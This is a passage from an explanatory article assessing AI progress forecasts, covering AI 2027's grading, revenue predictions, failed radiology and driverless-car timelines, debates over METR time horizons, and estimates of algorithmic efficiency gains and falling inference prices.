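At a pace of 65%, twelve months of real progress match about eight months in the scenario. OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company at $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the increase took six months instead of two, a pace of about one third.

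The AI Futures Project graded 15 quantities, seven of which concerned computing power. To stop those seven from dominating, it combined the results within each category before combining the categories. This gave figures between 58% and 66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 quantities directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The scenario was too fast by all these measures, but how much too fast depends on how the results are combined.

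- **Programming:** The scenario put SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%.
- **Time horizon:** The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the authors' model. It grew at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- **AI's help with research:** This was behind the scenario, mainly because the authors now think they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.
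- **Computing power:** Growth was mostly on pace, although the authors doubted that any company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario.

The authors judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on pace, including one that the first wave of AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They graded their own work, and grading a description such as "impressive" takes more judgment than grading a number.

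AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) still put the pace at about 65%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Some of that rise came from removing older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

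Some predictions for 2026 were clearly wrong. The scenario had the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors saw no sign of this. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which a poll showed had not risen as they expected. The AI Digest respondents had made the same mistake a year earlier.

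### Revenue

Most of these forecasts use annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the past year's revenue.

| Forecast | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median, for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cotra, for the same three companies at the end of 2025 | $17 billion | about $30.5 billion |
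| AI 2027, for the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Panel's superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Cotra, for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 | $110 billion | not yet settled |
| Todd, for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 | $225 billion | not yet settled |

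The AI Digest respondents started from an outdated figure and also underestimated growth. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw, their median implied 3.4-fold growth, while revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Revenue ended up at 1.9 times the forecast, which combines a factor of about 1.36 from the starting figure and 1.4 from growth. On this calculation, nearly half of the miss came from the outdated starting figure rather than from the pace of AI in 2025.

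Forecasters later adjusted their forecasts. For December 2026, Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion, a wide range that allows for another year of unusual growth. Todd thought his median of $225 billion might be too high, which would make it his only forecast to miss in that direction.

Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, which a benchmark can't show directly. But it also depends on prices, how many people have heard of a product and whether the company has enough processors to meet demand. So a revenue forecast can be too low even when its author was right about what the models could do.

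### Was almost everyone too slow?

In October 2026 Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were the only group he found too optimistic, though just slightly.

The panel's results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% time horizon support him, as does its forecast of AI use at work. Most people on the panel expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Todd's own record also supports his view. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his ranges or on course to be, and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low.

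However, the timing of the review favours his conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as AI passes the number, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Anyone scoring such forecasts in October will therefore find more that were too low than too high, even if the final errors are evenly balanced. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions had reached their closing date. Its benchmark forecasts were much more balanced, with two clearly too low, one too high and two about right.

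The AI Digest respondents' success on benchmarks doesn't show that AI researchers in general had caught up. The respondents had chosen to take part, mostly after AI Digest reached them on X or through its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at everything within about five years. The panel is broader, and its median forecast was still far too low. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than either group, too fast on most measures.

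Progress was also slower than some other forecasters had thought plausible. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 had reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. He estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

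Todd is generous in describing company leaders as only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. By the AI Futures Project's measure, taking 18 months instead of six is a pace of 33%, well below the grade AI 2027 received. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by 2026.

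Few of the panel's questions have answers yet, because many concern 2030 or 2040. The early results are also not fully independent, since the same new models raised the scores in mathematics and programming and brought in much of the revenue. These results are strong evidence that the typical panel member underestimated AI's progress on well-defined technical tasks in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about the same people's forecasts for the 2030s or about work that no benchmark covers.

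## Where has AI fallen short of expectations?

AI has fallen furthest short of predictions that it would soon take over whole occupations or operate freely in the physical world. It also does worse on ordinary, loosely specified work than its benchmark scores suggest. On one test built from real freelance jobs, though, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year.

### Predictions that came due

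In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. *The algorithm will see you now* (Mousa, 2025) reported that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than ten years earlier.

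Hinton's narrower point about reading images has proved more accurate. In 2017 a Stanford team's system detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the radiologists it was compared with, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. But by one count that Mousa cites, radiologists spend only about a third of their working time reading images, and a system that does well at one hospital may do worse at another. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong.

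The timetables for driverless cars failed more plainly.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: cars with no steering wheel, in large numbers, for ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
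| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Brin's prediction was about three years too early for a service in one city, and people still drive nearly all the world's cars. Progress on other physical work has also been slow. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Laundry folding had already missed its predicted date when Alexander checked the 2016 survey.

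Musk's dates for general AI have slipped in the same way. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "next year" or within two years, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. AI has passed every human on some tasks, as it now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but tests of ordinary paid work show that it has not done so on every task.

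These failed forecasts came from a few famous people, several of whom had products to sell. Broader groups were more cautious. The researchers who answered Grace's 2016 survey, for example, expected AI to be able to drive a truck in about 2027. What was "originally expected" therefore depends on who was forecasting. Someone who relied on Hinton or Musk in 2016 would have found the next ten years slow.

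### Results on real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis, and the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and count it as a success only if a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

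When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, which would be about 99 projects. The same announcement lists roughly 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best score roughly doubled within the autumn.

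People who cite the index as evidence against AI's progress usually cite the first figure. Even at the second figure, the best model fails on almost six projects in ten, and a client who can't tell which ones failed must check them all. But the success rate rose 16-fold in 13 months, which is among the fastest increases on any test of practical work.

Epoch AI ran a stricter test on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would.

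Models can average 82% with a pass rate of zero because a report can be mostly right and still unfit to publish. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people, so it is risky to let them check their own work.

In its November update, METR reported that it had asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI has found that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times in those fields, but they can't reward a good choice of research question as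 easily.

### Naam's argument about time horizons

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of task that AI can do in practice. He compares METR-style time horizons with records of how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so he uses time horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index. At 80% success, the estimates for the relevant models are 33 times as long as the time horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as inside Google. For the AI 2027 scenario, which its authors have graded as too fast, the ratios are 111 and 114.

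Naam also compares the internal figures with the best model anywhere on 1 September 2026. He puts that model's estimated 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam's source for OpenAI is the company's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Its main figures, which appear in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), measure how often agents completed delegated research tasks without human help. Two of these figures are enough for a rough check on Naam. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Fitting the same kind of curve to the two figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups of tasks, gives the time horizons in the last two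 rows of the table.

| Inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his claim about OpenAI looks sound. But the 16-minute figure is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the implied 80% time horizon would be 24 minutes.

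The implied time horizon at 50% success grew from 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. That is a doubling about every five months, which is between METR's estimated doubling times of 131 and 196 days. The implied horizon at 80% success hardly grew. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. On this evidence, agents inside OpenAI became able to complete many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

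Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference. Google's figures are not directly comparable. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

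Naam's critics argue, among other things, that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The 26.7-hour figure is far above anything METR had measured at 80% success, but a large gap remains without that figure. METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May. At METR's faster doubling time, this would have reached almost six hours by September, nearly 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

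Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when Naam switches to the best model from any company, but not the initial 33, which comes from comparing estimates and results for the same models. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation for Claude.

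Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible, for example because an idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to a file. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, since METR times most of them by having people complete them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Removing the impossible tasks from the October figures would raise the implied 80% time horizon from 16 minutes to about 33 minutes, and cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 16.

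The largest part of the gap probably comes from whose time is counted. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and warns that its two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would be quicker. In METR's original 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's figures refer to its own researchers' time, a 12-minute task would take a newcomer between one and about three and a half hours, and Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to roughly 2 to 7.

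OpenAI's main figures also leave out tasks that an agent finished with some human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in an earlier OpenAI analysis, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the unaided success rate of 35% would imply a total rate of more than 70% once tasks finished with help are included.

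The trend is uncertain because researchers changed which tasks they delegated to agents. The Rundown AI points out that some of the rise could come from researchers choosing tasks better. But they were also giving agents more complex work, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

Naam is right that a 24-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can replace a company's own expert for three working days. His evidence on the pace of progress is weaker, because OpenAI's data cover only a few months and the time horizon at 50% success grew about as fast as METR's trend.

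### Is the growth really exponential?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, question the shape of METR's curve. They took METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential one. If d is a model's release date, the curve is

time horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(ad + b)))

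where a, b and γ are constants that they estimate from the data. The curve looks exponential at first. It is steepest at its inflection point, where the time horizon is half of γ, and then flattens out as it approaches γ. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's. They acknowledge that this comparison is less decisive than it looks, because they minimised errors in the time horizon itself while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Errors in the time horizon itself depend almost entirely on the few newest models, whereas using the logarithm gives a model with a time horizon of two minutes as much weight as one with two hours. METR objects that the early part of an S-shaped curve is almost identical to an exponential one, so tiny changes in the data produce very different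 estimates of where the curve levels off.

Later results have exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-shaped curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The level at the inflection point was presumably lower, so the ceiling, which is twice that level, would be below about four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, as corrected in March 2026, was about 12 hours. The 80% time horizon also rose from 25 minutes in late 2025 to 3.1 hours in May 2026. METR changed its tasks in between, which lengthened some estimates, but by far too little to explain a sevenfold increase.

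Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It represents AI's ability by multiplying two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning that developers have added since 2024. They prove that a product of such curves can look exponential while new technologies keep arriving, but flattens after the last one. They estimate that basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

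This model fits the past data less closely than Ge and colleagues' simple curve, and it can't predict whether another breakthrough is coming. They still call continued exponential growth plausible. But they show that 15 data points are too few to determine whether it will continue, and that anyone who extends METR's line by several years is also predicting further breakthroughs.

### Changing tests and shared sources

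In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support his planned analysis. He gathered records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Predicting ability from training compute requires data on both for the same systems, but only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. Companies had disclosed too little to estimate the training compute of any closed 2026 model in his sample. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon.

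Changing a test can also change the apparent pace of progress, even if the models stay the same. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both its old and its new set of tasks. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR reported after the switch. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the new tasks. The new tasks may well be the better measure, but forecasters who made predictions on the old scale shouldn't be penalized for the difference.

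With only seven systems, the link between the scales is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. He suggests that anyone revising a benchmark should run a planned group of older and newer models on both versions.

Costa's last concern is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his records came from METR's time horizon programme. Weighted by how many results each source supplied, the collection is about as varied as one drawn equally from two sources. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI, all 52 results will be too high. Costa also chose his systems partly for the analysis he had planned, so the proportions describe his sample, not the whole field.

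Costa argues that a forecast that gives a date should also name the version of the test, the rules for running it and the computing power each model may use. His criticisms apply most to claims about exact doubling times. They apply much less to the mathematics forecasts that AI beat, the companies' revenue or the rise in the Remote Labor Index, because none of these depends on METR's tasks.

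## How fast have algorithms improved, and who foresaw it?

Better algorithms and data have probably cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of at least two each year, and perhaps ten. A well-known 2020 measurement put the factor at about 1.7, so anyone who relied on it expected slower progress. Later estimates vary so widely that it is hard to say how much slower.

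### Measuring a better algorithm

If one method reaches a given score with 10^24 operations of training compute and a later method reaches the same score with 10^23, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. The "algorithm" here usually includes the training data as well as the network design and training procedure, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

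Researchers combine efficiency and raw computing in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Suppose a laboratory uses five times as much training compute as it did two years ago, and its methods are nine times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 45-fold, which means its new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods and 45 times the compute.

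Laboratories rarely train the same model with old and new methods, so researchers usually have to estimate the gain from models that already exist. They fit performance against training compute for models of different years, then ask how much less compute reaches the same score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the equation

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

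where the score is a single measure of ability that they derived from 38 benchmarks, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, so that only the compute differed. They then measured how fast b rose among the best models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of

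e^(Δb / k)

Their central values were Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give about sixfold a year.

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer greatly. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all generations of Meta's Llama. The first two gave rates of about fivefold and fourfold a year. The third gave twentyfold, and they did not know why. Their full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold.

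A simpler method is to pick one level of performance and track how the training compute used to reach it falls over time. Few models perform near any one level, so comparing a single pair can give an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that at that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 240 million, in a year.

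### From image recognition to language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI took image classifiers from successive years and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold. Efficiency had therefore improved 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 15 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made a similar estimate for text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, comparing how well each predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

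That trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. The training compute of leading models grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Of the doublings in effective compute, 20 came from more computing and about 14 from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues warned that the 22,000-fold figure was an extrapolation, since their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

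More recent estimates are mostly higher and less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives threefold a year, with a range of two to six. Epoch AI lists several others, including threefold (two to 40) from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and a guess of twentyfold (two to 200) from Scher (2025). Epoch AI's own best guess, which also counts gains from post-training, is tenfold.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Gain over four years |
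|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | none given | 9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 64-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3-fold | 2 to 6 | 81-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | about 1,300-fold |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10,000-fold |

Even the narrowest of the recent ranges becomes very wide within a few years. Over four years, a twofold yearly gain compounds to 16-fold, a threefold gain to 81-fold and a sixfold gain to 1,296-fold. If a training run occupies 10,000 chips today, a run of the same length four years from now would need 625 of the same chips at the slow rate, 123 at the middle rate and a single eight-chip server at the fast rate.

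The estimates could also be too high. Epoch AI's writer, who worked on one of the earlier estimates, acknowledges that it wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

### Where the gains come from

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that network design explains a gain that large, because the two designs are not very different, which means much of the gain must come from something else.

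The largest change in design came in 2017, when Google introduced the transformer. Many of the best language models had until then been long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another directly, so it can link distant words easily, and chips can process the whole passage in parallel during training. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to a transformer improved performance as much as using about seven times the compute, though their data were consistent with anything from three to 46 times. A later design, the mixture of experts, divides the network into parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which is equivalent to roughly doubling the compute again.

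Developers have also become much better at choosing training data. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, open collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to predict which pages would improve results most. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared the effects of the newer data and of six years of changes to the models themselves, and found that the data accounted for most of the improvement. Patel and Han, who wrote the paper, still call it "naive" to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

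Beren Millidge had made a similar case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Part of his evidence is that developers now write much of their training text with other models. In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A laboratory also can't use distillation to overtake the best model, because it needs a better model to learn from, so catching up is easier than leading. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives an estimate of the catch-up rate in its title, though one commenter on the post thought it too high.

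Training recipes are the settings and procedures for pre-training, such as how much to adjust the model's weights at each step. One of the most valuable changes was to the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

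Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning on reasoning. A developer has the model attempt problems with checkable answers many times, then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. This fails if the model never succeeds, because there is nothing to reward. Millidge counts the technique partly as a gain from data, because better pre-training made models good enough to find some correct answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI and its chips, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

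Models can also use more computation when they answer, by writing out more intermediate steps. Scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the length doubles, so each further gain takes more computation than the last. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, reinforcement learning enables new tasks largely by teaching a model to make good use of a longer answer. By one estimate, the early reasoning models' advantage was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute.

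Finally, developers connect models to tools. A surrounding program passes the model's requests to a search engine or runs the code it has written, then returns the result and lets it try again. This turns the model into an agent without changing its weights. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that most individual improvements made after pre-training, including tools, had the same effect on performance as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Most yearly estimates of algorithmic efficiency include little of this gain because companies publish little about the compute they use after pre-training.

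### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction implied by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

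Much of the answer seems to be that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. When they set a more demanding level of performance, its lead over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They then extended the two trends to the scale of a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations:

| Source of gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
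| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

This total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data may account for some of the difference, as may errors in the extrapolation.

If gains from better algorithms grow with scale, laboratories with the most computing power benefit far more than small ones, and no single yearly figure applies to everyone. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency about 20-fold. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power every two years, would give a 32-fold gain over the same period.

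The rate also depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. If laboratories stopped inventing anything and trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, efficiency would still appear to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's lead widens with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the efficiency advantage would stay at twofold. Over four years the first comparison would suggest a sevenfold gain, even though rebuilding today's model at the end of that period would take as much compute as it does now.

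This makes the extrapolation from 10,000 chips to eight much less reliable than the arithmetic alone would suggest. Ho and colleagues had similarly said that their own figures were not compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones.

The scale argument also has weaknesses. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend about 100,000-fold beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have let the LSTM keep up for longer. Epoch AI points out that models recently improved a great deal in a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

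### The falling price of a given score

The price of getting answers from AI models has fallen even faster than the compute needed for training. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

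In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The pace varies by subject and by how long ago a model first reached a given level of performance. Prices fell seven- to tenfold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors match it.

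Other estimates vary more. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies that these costs fall about 64-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cites one earlier study that found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a second.

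A falling price doesn't measure algorithms directly. It also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins:

fall in price = cheaper hardware × better algorithms × thinner margins and other causes

A 13-fold fall in price in a year is 3.7 halvings. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. If that compares growth rates, hardware accounts for about 0.6 of a halving a year, or a 1.5-fold fall. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the MIT group looked only at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so competition should keep margins low. It then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the result, an improvement of about threefold a year.

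| Cause | Yearly fall in price | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Thinner margins and everything else | 2.9-fold | 1.5 |
| Total | 13-fold | 3.7 |

On these figures, algorithms explain a little over two fifths of the fall. The split is rough because the numbers come from different models and benchmarks, and margins are assigned whatever the other causes don't explain. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier paper from the same group, put the contribution of algorithms at three- to tenfold. At tenfold, algorithms and hardware would explain the whole fall and leave nothing for margins.

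Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that prices are low partly because AI companies sell at a loss and investors cover the difference. Another reader expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because that cost includes failed attempts and the time a person spends checking the result.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the threefold figure for training alongside the threefold figure for prices and a guess of fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The two threefold figures may match only by coincidence, because the first is about the compute needed to build a model and the second is about the cost of running it. A model can become cheaper to run without needing any less compute to train.

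### What forecasters expected

There are few dated forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, so the best test is what a careful person would have predicted from the evidence at the time. In 2020 that evidence included the image-recognition result of 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to a gain of about ninefold over four years. At threefold a year, the central figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the same gain takes two years. Cotra's biological anchors model, also from 2020, assumed slow progress in algorithms too. Epoch AI thinks this assumption may have made the model's date for human-level AI more than a decade too late.

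People who extended newer trends then underestimated the progress that came with reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reconstructs the forecast that someone would have made at the start of September 2024 from the overall ability of the best models, and finds that it would have been slightly too low for the following year. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning.

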